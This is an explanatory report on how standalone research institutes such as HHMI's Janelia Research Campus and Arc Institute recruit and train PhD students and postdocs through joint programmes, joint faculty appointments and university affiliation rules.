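# How research institutes without degree programmes train graduate students and postdocs

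## Why an institute without degrees needs universities

A standalone research institute is a research organisation with its own laboratories, staff and money that is legally separate from any university. Such institutes often do the same kind of science as university departments and compete with them for the same people. But most cannot award a PhD, the research doctorate that a scientist normally needs before leading a laboratory. An institute that wants graduate students therefore needs an agreement with a university, which determines who chooses, supervises, pays and examines the students. Alternatively, the institute can hire people who already have a PhD, or train people without giving them a degree. Anyone who founds an independent institute for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, faces the same choice.

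Two American biology institutes connect with students through universities in different ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organisation that funds biomedical research, opened the Janelia Research Campus in Ashburn, Virginia, in 2006. HHMI announced it as a place where small groups could work on long, risky projects without teaching or writing grant applications. Janelia awards no degrees, and PhD students now come to it through joint programmes with Johns Hopkins University. Arc Institute, which Silvana Konermann, Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison founded in Palo Alto, California, in 2021, studies complex diseases and builds AI models of cells. It has 14 investigator laboratories and more than 400 people, and it connects with students mainly through its scientists' joint faculty appointments at Stanford, UC Berkeley and UCSF.

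### How a scientist trains in the United States

An American PhD in biology usually begins with an application to a university programme, and a faculty committee decides whom to admit. Programmes generally give students a stipend for living expenses, tuition and health insurance, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), so a PhD student is more like a paid apprentice than a fee-paying undergraduate.

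Courses take up much of the first year or two. A typical student at Washington University in St. Louis takes two or three in the first semester and one or two in each of the next two or three semesters. During this period students also do rotations, trial periods of weeks or months in different laboratories, before choosing a supervisor. Stanford Biosciences' *PhD Academic Milestones* sets a minimum of two rotations, while biology students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) do four. Rotations are the last chance for a student and a potential supervisor to find out that they cannot work together before they commit to each other. The student then joins one laboratory under its principal investigator (PI), the scientist who heads it, and normally stays there for four years or more.

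The student next takes a qualifying examination. UCSF's *Progression*, an outline of the PhD at the University of California, San Francisco, places it before the end of the second year. At Stanford the student writes a research proposal and presents it to a few faculty members. A student who passes becomes a formal candidate for the degree. From then on, a thesis committee of faculty members monitors the student's progress and approves the thesis. It meets once a year at first and more often later. The last step is the defence, in which the student submits the written thesis, gives a public seminar and sits a closed oral examination. An American biology PhD normally takes five to six years, and in 2019 UCSD reported a median time to the defence of 5.8 years.

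Most people who want a laboratory of their own then become postdocs, researchers with a PhD in a temporary training post under a PI. *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 40,000 postdocs in American biomedical research. Postdocs can do science full time, but their pay is low for their level of education, and most have to wait longer to pursue their own ideas. PhD holders were 37 on average when they started their first tenure-track job.

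Europe differs mainly at the start of the PhD. A student there often arrives with a master's degree, applies to work with a particular supervisor and starts research at once, and the PhD commonly takes three or four years. Research institutes can be prominent in doctoral training there too. *Models of Inspiration*, Janelia's account of the laboratories that HHMI studied when it planned the campus, reports that each group leader at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) may add one new PhD student a year, and almost all do. It also rates EMBL's graduate programme as arguably the most competitive in Europe in its fields.

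### What the university supplies

An institute with good laboratories can offer the research years of a PhD as well as a university can, and perhaps better, but it lacks most of the other parts of a PhD programme.

The hardest part to acquire is degree-granting authority, the legal right to award a degree such as the PhD, which is usually backed by accreditation. In the United States, the states grant this right. In Janelia's home state, the Code of Virginia's *§ 23.1-219. Council certification; requirements and prohibitions* bars a school from enrolling students or offering degrees until the State Council of Higher Education has certified it or found it exempt. An uncertified school may not call itself a college or university. In New York, the Board of Regents authorises the institution, and the State Education Department registers each programme of study. The New York State Education Department's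 *Authorization and Accreditation* treats accreditation as separate from both.

Accreditation is a judgement by a private association that a school meets an acceptable standard. Hegji (2024) describes the usual procedure in *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. The school writes a detailed study of itself, and a team of volunteers, mostly faculty and administrators from other institutions, visits to check it and reports to the accrediting agency. The agency looks at the curriculum, faculty, facilities and finances. It makes the decision and repeats the review every few years, usually at intervals of no more than ten. Hegji calls the process voluntary, and federal law does not require it, but a school without accreditation cannot take part in the main federal student aid programmes. The word "voluntary" is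 also misleading for a new degree-granting institute because Virginia requires full accreditation of the schools its rules cover, and California requires a new school to be accredited or on a timetable towards accreditation.

If an institute started its own PhD programme in California, its first few cohorts would face a risk that students at established universities don't, because the programme could lose its approval before they finished. Under the California Bureau for Private Postsecondary Education's *Accreditation Related Statutes and Regulations*, an unaccredited institution can get provisional approval for at most two degree programmes. It must reach candidacy with an accrediting agency within two years and full accreditation within five, and it must warn each student in writing, before enrolment, that its approval depends on this. If it misses a deadline, the state automatically suspends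 its degree programmes, and it must stop enrolling students and arrange for current students to finish. A student who enrolled on the first day and took UCSD's median of 5.8 years to complete a PhD would still be working on the thesis when the five-year deadline passed. The programme could still survive, because the Bureau can grant extensions of up to five years in total, including where an accrediting agency's own conditions on enrolment or graduation make the delay necessary.

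Less obviously, an institute without degrees can also lack the right to supervise students. Stanford University's *4.8.1 Doctoral Degrees, Dissertations & Dissertation Reading Committees* requires a student's principal advisor to belong to the Academic Council, which is roughly Stanford's own professors. An outsider may serve as co-advisor alongside the principal advisor. The committee that reads and approves the thesis has three to five members. Outsiders may hold one of three or four seats, or two of five, and each needs the department's approval and, normally, a PhD. Even a full professor at another university counts as an outsider. A Stanford professor who leaves may stay on as co-advisor, but the student must find a new principal advisor on the Council. An institute scientist with no Stanford professorship could therefore direct a student's project every day for four years and still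 need a Stanford professor to be the advisor of record.

An institute could run its own admissions and courses, but it would need people to read applications, interview candidates and teach a first-year curriculum broad enough for students who have not yet chosen a subject. In 2019, Janelia had 41 laboratories headed by group leaders (its term for PIs), in a handful of fields, and HHMI had promised its scientists freedom from teaching. Offering a full set of graduate courses would have meant giving them teaching duties again, which some had come to Janelia to avoid.

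An institute doesn't need a university to hire postdocs. Postdocs already have their doctorates, and they have no required courses or committee examinations, so the institute can hire them as it hires other employees.

### Why institutes want trainees, and why some want few

The most obvious reason for an institute to take PhD students, despite the trouble they bring, is labour. Alberts and colleagues observed that trainees (graduate students and postdocs) do the great majority of American biomedical research. Bourne (2013), in *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, called the idea that trainees are the research workforce an axiom of the system, though he thought it harmful. Trainees also cost less than staff scientists, who are experienced researchers in long-term posts without a laboratory of their own. But the saving is smaller than the gap in salaries because beginners often take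 a long time to become productive, as Alberts and colleagues argued against laboratory heads who resist hiring staff.

Those laboratory heads also tend to believe that permanent staff are less creative and less hardworking than trainees. Alberts and colleagues reported this belief but offered no measurements for or against it. It is probably the weakest, or at least the least tested, of the usual arguments for trainees. Newly hired staff scientists also bring techniques and questions from elsewhere, just as new trainees do.

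The argument from recruitment and influence has better examples to support it. HHMI's planners found that four of the HHMI investigators of the day had taken their PhDs at the Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, and twelve had been postdocs there, far more than at any other foreign institution. The laboratory never had more than 250 scientists and support staff. The count cannot separate the effect of the training from the quality of the people who went there, but either way the laboratory's former trainees ended up running groups in another country. In their 2019 retrospective, *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, Janelia's director, Rubin, and HHMI's president, O'Shea, hoped for something similar, expecting people trained at Janelia to change the institutions they moved to and to help spot future recruits.

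In the same retrospective, Rubin and O'Shea also made the case for keeping trainees few, writing that collaborative, risky, long-term projects suit graduate students and postdocs less well than career staff. They did not spell out why, but the rules of the PhD suggest some reasons. A thesis has to be an original contribution, and Stanford requires students who draw on joint work to explain clearly which part was their own. A student who spends five years as one of thirty people mapping the wiring of a fly's brain may do excellent work and still have trouble filling a thesis with it. Postdocs have no thesis to write, but they will soon be looking for jobs, and in that market credit depends on their position in a paper's list of authors. Trainees also leave, often soon after they become really useful.

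Janelia therefore gave much of its shared work to career scientists. Staff fill almost all the posts in its shared technical facilities and in its project teams, which turn a tool invented in one laboratory into a product that hundreds of laboratories can use. These are long-term jobs, although HHMI gives nobody tenure. Janelia's small laboratories also leave little room for students. A new group leader receives money for two laboratory members, so a single PhD student would be half the group.

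*Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* recommended hiring more staff scientists to reduce reliance on trainees, but acknowledged that staff scientists cost more than trainees and that their posts often lack stability and room for promotion. HHMI can pay for such careers out of its own funds. An institute that depends on successive grants might be able to make commitments only to students and postdocs.

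### Five routes

A standalone institute that wants trainees has five ways to get them. The first two depend on an affiliation agreement, the contract that sets out how an institute and a university share people, money, space and inventions.

1. A joint graduate programme is a PhD programme in which the university admits the student and awards the degree, and the student does the thesis research at the institute. The university controls admission. Applicants to Janelia's neuroscience programme, for instance, fill in the Johns Hopkins application, and Janelia refers them to an admission committee for the decision.

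2. A joint appointment is a scientist's holding of a post at the institute and a faculty position at a university at the same time. The university again controls admission, and the student chooses the laboratory afterwards, so the institute's scientists have to attract students who could go to any other laboratory in the programme. Arc Institute takes PhD students from its three partner universities. At Carnegie Science's embryology department in Baltimore, an older case, all the staff members hold adjunct (secondary, usually unpaid) faculty posts at Johns Hopkins.

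3. An in-house graduate school is one that the institute runs under its own degree-granting authority. The institute controls admission. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island in New York, has a doctoral programme of this kind on its campus.

4. Direct hiring brings in people who have finished the PhD, either as postdocs or as independent fellows, recent graduates who run a small group of their own for a fixed term instead of doing a postdoc. There is no admission in the academic sense. The institute decides whom to employ, and for a postdoc the choice usually lies with the PI. Arc's Science Fellows, who go straight from the doctorate to leading their own research, are independent fellows.

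5. A non-degree fellowship is a paid, mentored research period, usually of months, that leads to no academic degree. The organisation that runs the fellowship chooses the fellows by whatever test it likes, and a fellow who later wants a PhD still has to apply to a university.

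## Janelia's joint PhD programme with Johns Hopkins

Students in Janelia's joint neuroscience PhD programme with Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore spend their first year at Hopkins, which awards the degree, and the rest of the PhD at Janelia. Few people earn PhDs this way. Janelia had about one PhD student for every two laboratories in 2019 and seems to have had about one for every five by early 2025.

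### From application to defence

A student who wants to work at Janelia applies only to the neuroscience programme at Hopkins, by 1 December. In a statement of interest, the student names one to four Janelia group leaders and briefly explains why their laboratories appeal. Hopkins asks all its neuroscience applicants to name faculty they would like to work with, so this is close to an ordinary Hopkins application.

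The programme admitted 6 of 724 applicants in 2026, according to Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Neuroscience Training Program (NTP)*. Janelia invites selected candidates to interviews on its campus during their recruitment visit to Hopkins. But Hopkins expects to hold its 2027 interviews online, so a student might accept a place without having seen Janelia. Janelia can presumably influence the choice through its interviews, but Hopkins makes the offers. Acceptances become binding on 15 April.

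The student moves to Baltimore in late August and spends a fairly normal first year taking courses and rotating through Hopkins laboratories. The degree requires an ethics course, several courses in neural cognition and six electives, according to Janelia. The student does the Janelia rotation in the summer, with free housing from Janelia, and then chooses where to do the thesis. A student who named four Janelia group leaders in the application can still join a laboratory in Baltimore, so Janelia may interview a student and wait more than a year before the student chooses a Hopkins professor instead.

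A student who picks Janelia moves to the campus and stays for the rest of the PhD. Janelia's *Joint Graduate Program in Neuroscience* describes a research mentor at Janelia and a "programmatic mentor" at Hopkins, who typically chairs the thesis committee. Because a Hopkins professor is responsible for the student's progress towards the degree, the group leader can direct the research without being the student's only link to the university. This avoids the supervision problem that Stanford's rules illustrate. In return, Janelia leaves the final judgement on its students' theses to Hopkins.

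Students can meet the remaining seminar and journal-club requirements at Janelia. Hopkins's neuroscience students take 5.9 years on average to finish, so a typical student would spend almost five years at Janelia. Students return to Hopkins for the defence. Under the 2023–24 terms, they received the Hopkins stipend and benefits in the first year and a Janelia stipend and health insurance after that.

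Students who become interested in Janelia only after starting at Hopkins can write directly to a group leader and arrange a rotation for the summer after their first year. If the rotation goes well, they can join the joint programme, provided that the advisers and the programme directors agree. Janelia can therefore recruit students who never mentioned it in their applications, as long as they hear about it after they arrive. They probably hear about it partly from Janelia's students, who help to host an annual boot camp for the department's new students and can attend the department's yearly retreat.

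### A second programme, for more than neuroscience

Janelia originally studied brain circuits and imaging, and later added a research area on how cells work together in organs. Its neuroscience students can work on subjects outside neuroscience, such as optical physics or structural biology. They still have to be admitted to a neuroscience programme and take its courses, which is an unusual route for a chemist or a cell biologist.

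Janelia (2023) announced a second route, through the Cross Disciplinary Graduate Program in Biomedical Sciences (XDBio), which Hopkins had started in 2019 for students whose interests span biology, engineering, computer science, physics, chemistry and medicine. From 2024, XDBio students could also train at Janelia, in any of its four research areas. Each student designs a personal curriculum with an advisory committee.

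XDBio otherwise resembles the neuroscience programme. According to Janelia's *Cross Disciplinary Graduate Program in Biomedical Sciences (XDBio)*, students also spend their first year at Hopkins and have a mentor at each institution, and the Hopkins mentor chairs the thesis committee. However, Hopkins gives Janelia's scientists a more formal place in XDBio. Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *XDBio Overview* counts them among the programme's training faculty, and applicants can name people they want to work with at either institution.

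XDBio students also appear to finish sooner. Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Cross Disciplinary Graduate Program* gives an average of 4.89 years, about a year less than in neuroscience. But the programme was seven years old in 2026, so slow students from its early classes may not have finished yet, and the average will probably rise when they do.

### The earlier partnerships with Chicago and Cambridge

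Before Janelia partnered with Johns Hopkins, HHMI announced a joint graduate programme with the University of Chicago and the University of Cambridge in 2005, the year before the campus opened. UChicago Medicine's *University of Chicago partners with HHMI to offer unique graduate bioscience program* (2005) presented Chicago as the only American way into the programme and Cambridge as the European one. Students would spend about a year at their university before moving to Janelia, have an adviser in each place, and finish in four or five years.

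Janelia had more control over selection under this plan than it has now. Candidates for the first class, due to start in autumn 2007, applied through Janelia's own website. HHMI asked them for a research proposal suited to a particular Janelia laboratory, and also asked the investigators it funded elsewhere to refer candidates. Janelia's scientists and professors from the two universities would interview candidates together at a four-day symposium on the Janelia campus. Successful applicants would join one of the universities and a particular Janelia research group at the same time. HHMI promised to pay all academic costs, plus health insurance and a stipend of $30,000 a year.

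This was closer to the European custom of applying to a supervisor than to the American custom of rotations. An institute that recruits this way knows which laboratory each incoming student will join. But HHMI's announcements did not promise rotations at Janelia, so a student and group leader might have discovered they were badly matched only after the student had moved to Virginia. At least one student, Javier Valdes-Aleman, had a much longer trial, first attending an undergraduate summer programme at Janelia and then working there as a laboratory technician. Valdes-Aleman later joined the PhD programme through Cambridge, with Marta Zlatic as supervisor at Janelia and Matthias Landgraf at Cambridge.

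Janelia's *Joint Graduate Program Alumni* lists 28 graduates, of whom 17 took their degrees at Cambridge, six at Hopkins and five at Chicago. One of the Cambridge graduates, Barrett Pfeiffer, worked in the laboratory of Rubin, Janelia's director.

Neither HHMI nor the two universities seem to have said publicly when the partnerships ended, or why. The last Chicago degree on the list dates from 2019 and the last Cambridge degree from 2021. If those students took the intended four or five years, Chicago's last student started around 2014 or 2015 and Cambridge's around 2016 or 2017. In February 2025, Janelia's *Meet Our Graduate Scholars* listed only Hopkins students, the earliest of whom had entered in 2018, which is consistent with these dates.

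Convenience may have been one reason. A student at Janelia can drive to Baltimore for a committee meeting and return the same day, while Cambridge students had to cross the Atlantic to defend their theses. An institute with two or three partner universities also has to handle each one's degree rules for a handful of students. These are guesses, and Janelia may have had a different reason, such as money or a change of staff at one of the universities.

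### How many students Janelia has had

The best count is from 2019, when Rubin and O'Shea reported that 190 people worked in Janelia's 41 laboratories. Half were postdocs, 40% were scientific staff and 10% were PhD students, or about 95, 76 and 19 people. The average laboratory had about 2.3 postdocs, 1.9 staff and 0.5 students, so at least half the laboratories probably had no PhD student.

Over Janelia's first 12 years, 23 people earned PhDs for research done there, or about two a year. That average understates the programme's pace, because the first class started in 2007 and the alumni list shows no degrees before 2012. From 2012 to 2019 the list shows 24 degrees, or three a year. Another 12 graduate or medical students had visited for a year or more by 2019. An institute can take such visitors without a joint programme, since they presumably remain students of their home universities.

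The numbers have fallen since. The alumni list shows only four graduates after 2019, the latest in 2023, though Janelia may not have kept it up to date. The February 2025 list of current students has eight names in five laboratories, three of which had two students each. The only recent figure for the number of laboratories is a rough one. *Program areas at Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, an undated profile on Cause IQ, a site that compiles information about nonprofits, lists 27 group leaders and 15 senior group leaders. Eight students among 42 group leaders is about one for every five laboratories. The number of students could recover a little, because the first XDBio students with access to Janelia started in 2024 and would still have been in Baltimore in February 2025.

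The loss of Cambridge and Chicago, which awarded 20 of the 24 degrees on the alumni list up to 2019, probably accounts for most of the fall. Hopkins has not made up the difference.

It is harder to find out what the graduates did next, because Janelia's alumni list gives each person's university, laboratory and thesis topic but not their later jobs. Even a full list of jobs would be weak evidence about the training, because there are only 28 graduates, most of them finished in 2017 or later, and people who win a place at Cambridge or Hopkins would often do well wherever they did their research.

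### Why there are so few

Janelia intended the programme to be small. In 2005, HHMI said it wanted "a small number of outstanding graduate students", and Janelia still calls both Hopkins programmes "intentionally small". Janelia says it keeps them small so that it can attend to each student's needs.

This is a weak explanation for the numbers. How much attention students get depends mostly on how many share a supervisor, and much less on how many are on campus. If each of the 41 group leaders had taken one student in 2019, Janelia would have had about twice as many students, and none would have shared a supervisor.

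The limit on group size probably matters more. When the campus opened in 2006, a group leader could have between two and six people. Rubin's reasons for the limit had little to do with students. In Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*, he argued that people cannot have meaningful interactions with more than about 20 others, so members of a 20-person group would hardly deal with anyone outside it, and Janelia wanted its groups to collaborate. HHMI also wanted group leaders to keep doing science themselves, which is difficult while managing a big team.

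Graduate students counted towards this limit, so a group leader who took one on had one place fewer for a postdoc or technician. HHMI's *Current Scientific Competitions*, a recruitment notice archived in 2013, describes the size-limited groups as consisting of postdocs, graduate students and technicians.

According to Janelia, a group leader at EMBL, the European laboratory, may take one new PhD student each year in addition to four or five technicians or postdocs, whom EMBL generally pays for. If a PhD takes three or four years, a group that takes a student every year will have three or four at once. A mature EMBL group has about ten people in total. HHMI could have copied this rule and limited only the other members of each group. Janelia's groups would have been larger, but still well short of the 20 people that worried Rubin.

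Even so, the limit can't explain why Janelia had five postdocs for every student. A group leader with four or five places could have given one to a student, but most seem not to have. Some may have preferred people who already knew how to do research.

The length of a PhD may also have put group leaders off. In 2019, a new group leader's first term was five years. A typical Hopkins student arrives with almost five years of the PhD still to go, so a student who joined in the leader's second year would still have been working on the thesis when the leader came up for review. A postdoc was a smaller commitment. Weir reported in *Janelia Farm staffing up*, published the week the campus opened in 2006, that postdoc appointments would come up for review every year. Rubin and O'Shea discuss neither consideration, so both are only inferences from the terms of employment.

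In 2005, HHMI argued that small groups and a highly interactive culture would make Janelia a good place to train students. Rubin later credited group leaders who did their own experiments with excellent mentoring at Bell Labs and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. The Cambridge laboratory was a major training centre despite its small groups. Having leaders at the bench probably reduces student numbers only by keeping groups small, not by leaving leaders with less need or time for students.

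Rubin and O'Shea's view that long, risky, collaborative projects suit career staff better than trainees is a good explanation of why the project teams have hardly any trainees. It explains the laboratories less well, because it applies to postdocs as much as to students, and half the people there were postdocs.

It has some extra force for students, who need a finished thesis. Rubin told Weir that a project at Janelia might need five years to show whether it was going in the right direction and ten to show whether it had really accomplished something. A student who joined at the start would have to write up at about the time the group found out whether the idea was any good. HHMI did not say whether this worried it when it planned the programme. In its 2005 announcement, Kevin Moses, who was in charge of training, said that PhD students bring a fresh perspective and start unexpected collaborations.

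Distance, which HHMI chose deliberately, is another possible cause. Rubin and O'Shea list geographical separation among Janelia's defining features because it protects the campus from the dominant academic culture. They acknowledge that isolation has drawbacks and say Janelia uses conferences and visitors to reduce them, but they do not connect isolation with student numbers.

The connection is easy to imagine, however. A first-year student in Baltimore meets Hopkins professors every week and rotates through their laboratories during the year. The Janelia rotation comes in the summer, when the student may already have a favourite laboratory, friends and a flat in Baltimore. Arc's scientists should find it easier to attract students, because they have university posts and work much closer to at least one of their partner universities.

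Yet distance alone can't have been decisive, since Cambridge, the most distant partner, produced the most graduates. The difference probably comes from when students chose their laboratory. HHMI's original plan gave Cambridge students a place in a Janelia group before their year in England, so they had little occasion to change their minds while there. Hopkins students choose at the end of their first year. The numbers are small, and Hopkins became a partner later, so it has had less time to produce graduates. Still, the comparison suggests that a remote institute should try to settle the choice of laboratory at admission, or at least get students onto its campus early in the first year.

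Janelia's dependence on Hopkins's admissions is likely to matter a great deal from now on, because the Hopkins neuroscience programme is admitting fewer students. According to Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Neuroscience*, the programme admitted 13 students in 2024, 8 in 2025 and 6 in 2026, while applications hardly changed, from 768 to 724. This dependence cannot explain why Janelia had so few students in 2019, when some of them still came from other universities. Nor does the recent fall in admissions explain the number of students in early 2025, because all eight had entered by 2023.

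The programme still had 118 students in August 2026, because earlier classes were much larger. Students take an average of 5.9 years to finish the PhD, so the programme would have to admit about 20 a year to stay at that size. If it admitted six a year, it would eventually shrink to about 35 students, shared among all the laboratories at Hopkins and Janelia that want neuroscience students.

The neuroscience programme does not give a reason for the drop, but Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Human Genetics and Genomics* attributes the genetics programme's smaller intake in 2026 to restrictions from the school. If the same restrictions apply to neuroscience, Janelia is losing potential students because of a decision unrelated to its own science or budget.

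XDBio helps only a little, because it belongs to the same School of Medicine. It had a goal of ten new students a year, according to Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *XDBio PhD Program*, but it admitted four in 2025 and four in 2026. Together, the two programmes took ten students in 2026. Even if all ten chose Janelia, which is very unlikely, more than 30 of its roughly 42 group leaders would get no new student from that year's intake.

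## Arc's joint faculty appointments at Stanford, UC Berkeley and UCSF

Most of Arc Institute's senior scientists are employed by Arc and are also professors at Stanford, UC Berkeley or UCSF. Unlike Janelia, Arc doesn't share a PhD programme with a university. PhD students at the three universities can join these scientists' laboratories in Palo Alto much as they would join any other professor's, so Arc doesn't need a special admissions track. It does need a university department to make each of these scientists a professor.

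### What Arc offers and what it can't

Arc calls its main PIs core investigators. Arc Institute's *Arc Core Investigators* describes eight-year renewable appointments with a guaranteed annual budget for a laboratory of up to 20 people. The laboratories typically have 8 to 20 members and are all in Arc's own building in Stanford Research Park, close to the university. Arc employs the core investigators, who "may have" a faculty appointment at one of the three partner universities.

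Arc cannot promise its investigators faculty appointments because it has no professorships to give. When the partnership began in 2021, Stanford explained in *Stanford collaboration with Arc Institute aims to expand academic, research and funding* that an Arc investigator could already hold a faculty position at a partner university or could receive one from a department there. Among Stanford's own faculty, only those in the School of Medicine were eligible at first. About a year later, Arc reported in *Building Arc's scientific community* that all four of its core investigators had faculty appointments and that new recruits might get them too, "at the discretion of the universities". In the same article, Arc advertised students from three top universities as a benefit of working there.

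Arc's terms suit PhD students better than Janelia's in some respects. A new Janelia group leader's first term was only about as long as a student's time on the campus, but an Arc investigator has eight years. A student who joined in the investigator's second or third year could spend five years on the thesis and still finish before the term ended. Arc's laboratories are also bigger. A student takes up only one place in a group of 15, so an Arc investigator gives up much less by taking a beginner.

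### Who can supervise

A job at Arc doesn't qualify anyone to be a Stanford PhD student's principal advisor, but a core investigator whose Stanford professorship brings membership of the Academic Council can advise the student and run the project in Arc's building. In a joint faculty search, for example, Arc and Stanford's Department of Bioengineering promise the person hired the same rights and privileges as the department's other faculty. Janelia's group leaders don't have this standing at Hopkins, so each of their students also has a Hopkins mentor.

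At UCSF, a professorship may not be enough for a core investigator to host first-year students. UCSF's *Lab Rotations*, which covers the PhD in biomedical sciences, requires at least three rotations in the first year, all with members of that programme's faculty. UCSF's *lab rotations*, which covers developmental and stem cell biology, has a similar rule. A core investigator with a UCSF professorship in neurology would therefore probably also have to join the faculty of a PhD programme before its new students could do rotations in the laboratory. A programme has little reason to refuse a well-funded laboratory, so this is unlikely to be a big obstacle, but it is another decision that Arc doesn't control.

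Arc and its partner universities do not seem to have published a rule on whether a student at one university can join the lab of an Arc investigator who holds a professorship at another. Arc Institute's *The Arc Model* says only that graduate students at the three universities can do their PhD research in Arc's laboratories. The universities' general rules suggest that such an arrangement is possible but somewhat awkward.

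Under Stanford University's rules, Hani Goodarzi, an Arc core investigator whose professorship is at UCSF, could only be a co-advisor to a Stanford student. This arrangement is easier at Arc than at most outside laboratories because some of Goodarzi's colleagues in the same building are Stanford professors, and one of them could be the principal advisor.

A UCSF student in biomedical sciences would run into the difficulty earlier, because the student couldn't use a required rotation to try out a Stanford professor's laboratory at Arc unless that professor also belonged to the UCSF programme's faculty. Berkeley may be more flexible. CCB's *Laboratory Rotations and Final Placement in a Thesis Laboratory*, which appears to come from Berkeley's Center for Computational Biology, lets students do one of their three rotations outside the programme, including at UCSF. This doesn't by itself allow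 them to do a whole thesis elsewhere.

Arc has partnerships with three universities, but each investigator probably recruits students mainly from one of them. Recruiting from the other two is possible but needs extra arrangements.

### Filling two jobs with one person

Arc can avoid asking for a new professorship by hiring someone who already has one. It accepts applications at any time from current faculty of all ranks at the three partner universities. Goodarzi was already an associate professor at UCSF when Arc announced the appointment in 2023, and Isha Jain was an assistant professor there before becoming a core investigator in 2024. However, Arc can't use this route to recruit a scientist from another part of the country.

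Arc runs what it calls coordinated searches, in which it and a university department look for one person to fill a post at each. The decisions come in a different order in the search with Stanford Bioengineering than in the one with UCSF Neurology.

The Stanford search is for an established scientist who would become a tenure-line associate or full professor. Candidates must apply separately to Arc and to the department. They presumably judge candidates partly by different standards, since Arc wants ambitious research on complex disease and the department also needs a colleague and teacher. Arc and the department must then agree on one candidate. Arc employs the successful candidate, funds the research and provides the laboratory, while Stanford provides the faculty appointment.

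In the UCSF search, candidates first applied only to Arc, ideally by 10 December 2024. Arc said those it selected would then be invited to apply for a concurrent position in the neurology department as an assistant, associate or full professor. They needed a medical or doctoral degree, postdoctoral training and a record of independent research that fitted the rank. The department would then recommend the candidate for appointment in the In Residence series, a University of California faculty track that carries a professor's rank but not tenure.

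The UCSF order saves most candidates a second application and gives Arc the first choice. UCSF loses little because it can still reject Arc's choice. However, Arc could spend months choosing someone UCSF then rejects. At Stanford, the department sees the candidates from the start, so a late disagreement seems less likely, but both organisations have more applications to read and candidates have more to write.

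The UCSF search seems to have worked fairly quickly. Arc Institute (2025) announced that John Pluvinage would join in late October as a core investigator and as an incoming assistant professor of neurology at UCSF. Arc didn't say how it had found Pluvinage, but his department and the timing match the search. The Stanford Bioengineering search, which Arc had announced in 2024, was still open. The order of the applications is not a good explanation for the difference, because Pluvinage had recently finished a residency and a postdoc, whereas the Stanford search is for a leader in the field, who probably already has a large laboratory and a good job.

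Arc announced in 2024 that two of its three new core investigators were joining through searches coordinated with other Stanford departments, one with Pathology and one with Genetics. If Pluvinage came through the neurology search, three of the five core investigators Arc has hired since 2023 came through coordinated searches, and the other two were already UCSF faculty. Arc had nine core investigators in late 2025 and has said it wants about 15, so it may need departments to approve several more appointments.

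### An investigator without a professorship

Arc sometimes announces an investigator before the university has finished its decision. In 2024 it introduced Christoph Thaiss, a new core investigator, as "being recommended" for an assistant professorship in pathology at Stanford, which it expected to come through in January 2025. It described two other scientists, Maayan Levy and Theo Roth, in the same way. Arc Institute's *Arc’s Scientific Community* now lists both Levy and Roth as assistant professors of pathology at Stanford. Most recommendations that get this far probably succeed, though Arc would have little reason to publicise one that failed.

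If Stanford turned an investigator down for a faculty appointment, Arc could still provide the salary, budget and laboratory, and the investigator could hire postdocs, technicians and staff scientists. But any Stanford student who joined the laboratory would need a formal supervisor from a different one. Students have many other laboratories to choose from, so many would reasonably choose a simpler arrangement.

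There seems to be no public example of a core investigator in this position. The nearest comparison is Arc's Science Fellows. *Arc Science Fellows Program*, a summary on the funding-listings website Grantable, says the fellowship is not a faculty position and does not automatically come with a university appointment.

The universities' discretion over faculty appointments also gives them a say in whom Arc hires. A scientist who wants PhD students, or a university post to fall back on if Arc doesn't renew the appointment, may refuse to come without a professorship, which effectively gives the department a veto. A department is also more likely to appoint someone whose work it recognises as part of its own field. This suits Arc, because neurobiology, immunology and computational biology clearly fit within existing departments at all three universities. An institute whose subject fell between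 departments would find it harder to get its scientists appointed.

### Teaching and promotion

Arc's core investigators can expect to do some teaching if they are also professors, whereas Janelia promised its group leaders freedom from it. Grantable's *Arc Core Investigator Program* says that core investigators can keep faculty appointments, along with the teaching responsibilities, and that graduate students may join their laboratories. The amount of teaching presumably varies by department and is negotiable, since the department knows that the investigator's main job is at Arc.

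Teaching also helps an institute recruit students, because a professor who lectures to first-years meets them before they choose a laboratory. Janelia's group leaders, who are based in Virginia, have little chance to do this.

Promotion could be a bigger problem than teaching. *The Arc Model* presents Arc as a way to free scientists from careers that depend on rapid publication, single-author credit and short projects. Arc can apply that principle when it decides whether to renew someone's eight-year term, but the university decides whether to promote the same person from assistant to associate professor. If the department's committee counts papers and looks for individual credit, an assistant professor at Arc still has good reason to publish often and seek that credit.

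Janelia's founders put their campus far from any university partly to avoid this influence. Arc has accepted some of it in return for students and professorships. The influence may be weak, especially if departments judge Arc's scientists by the ambition of their work. But it is too early to tell, because the assistant professors who came through the Stanford searches have held their posts for only about two years.

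### The office that makes it work

Arc needs administrators to deal with three universities, and two of its job advertisements describe their work. One of them, *Academic Affairs Coordinator*, dates from when Arc had nearly 100 people. The coordinator keeps faculty and student records and handles fellowships, grants and payments for both groups. When a student joins, the coordinator collects the student's information, contacts the faculty mentor and helps run an onboarding session.

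The coordinator also works with the universities on "student progression", which presumably means making sure students pass the required stages of the PhD on time. Students at Arc are subject to the policies of both Arc and a university, so if a problem comes up, the coordinator helps work out which rules apply. The universities differ in many small ways, including the number of rotations. Even within UCSF, a rotation lasts ten weeks in biomedical sciences and six in developmental and stem cell biology.

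The other advertisement, Arc Institute's *Program Manager, University Relations & Academic Affairs*, is more recent, from a time when Arc had more than 300 people. The programme manager runs Arc's grants to university faculty, brings new investigators on board, helps to plan the institute's relations with its partners, and reports to a head of university relations and academic affairs. The coordinator's advertisement also mentions an academic affairs manager, so Arc has created at least four posts of this kind, though not necessarily all at the same time.

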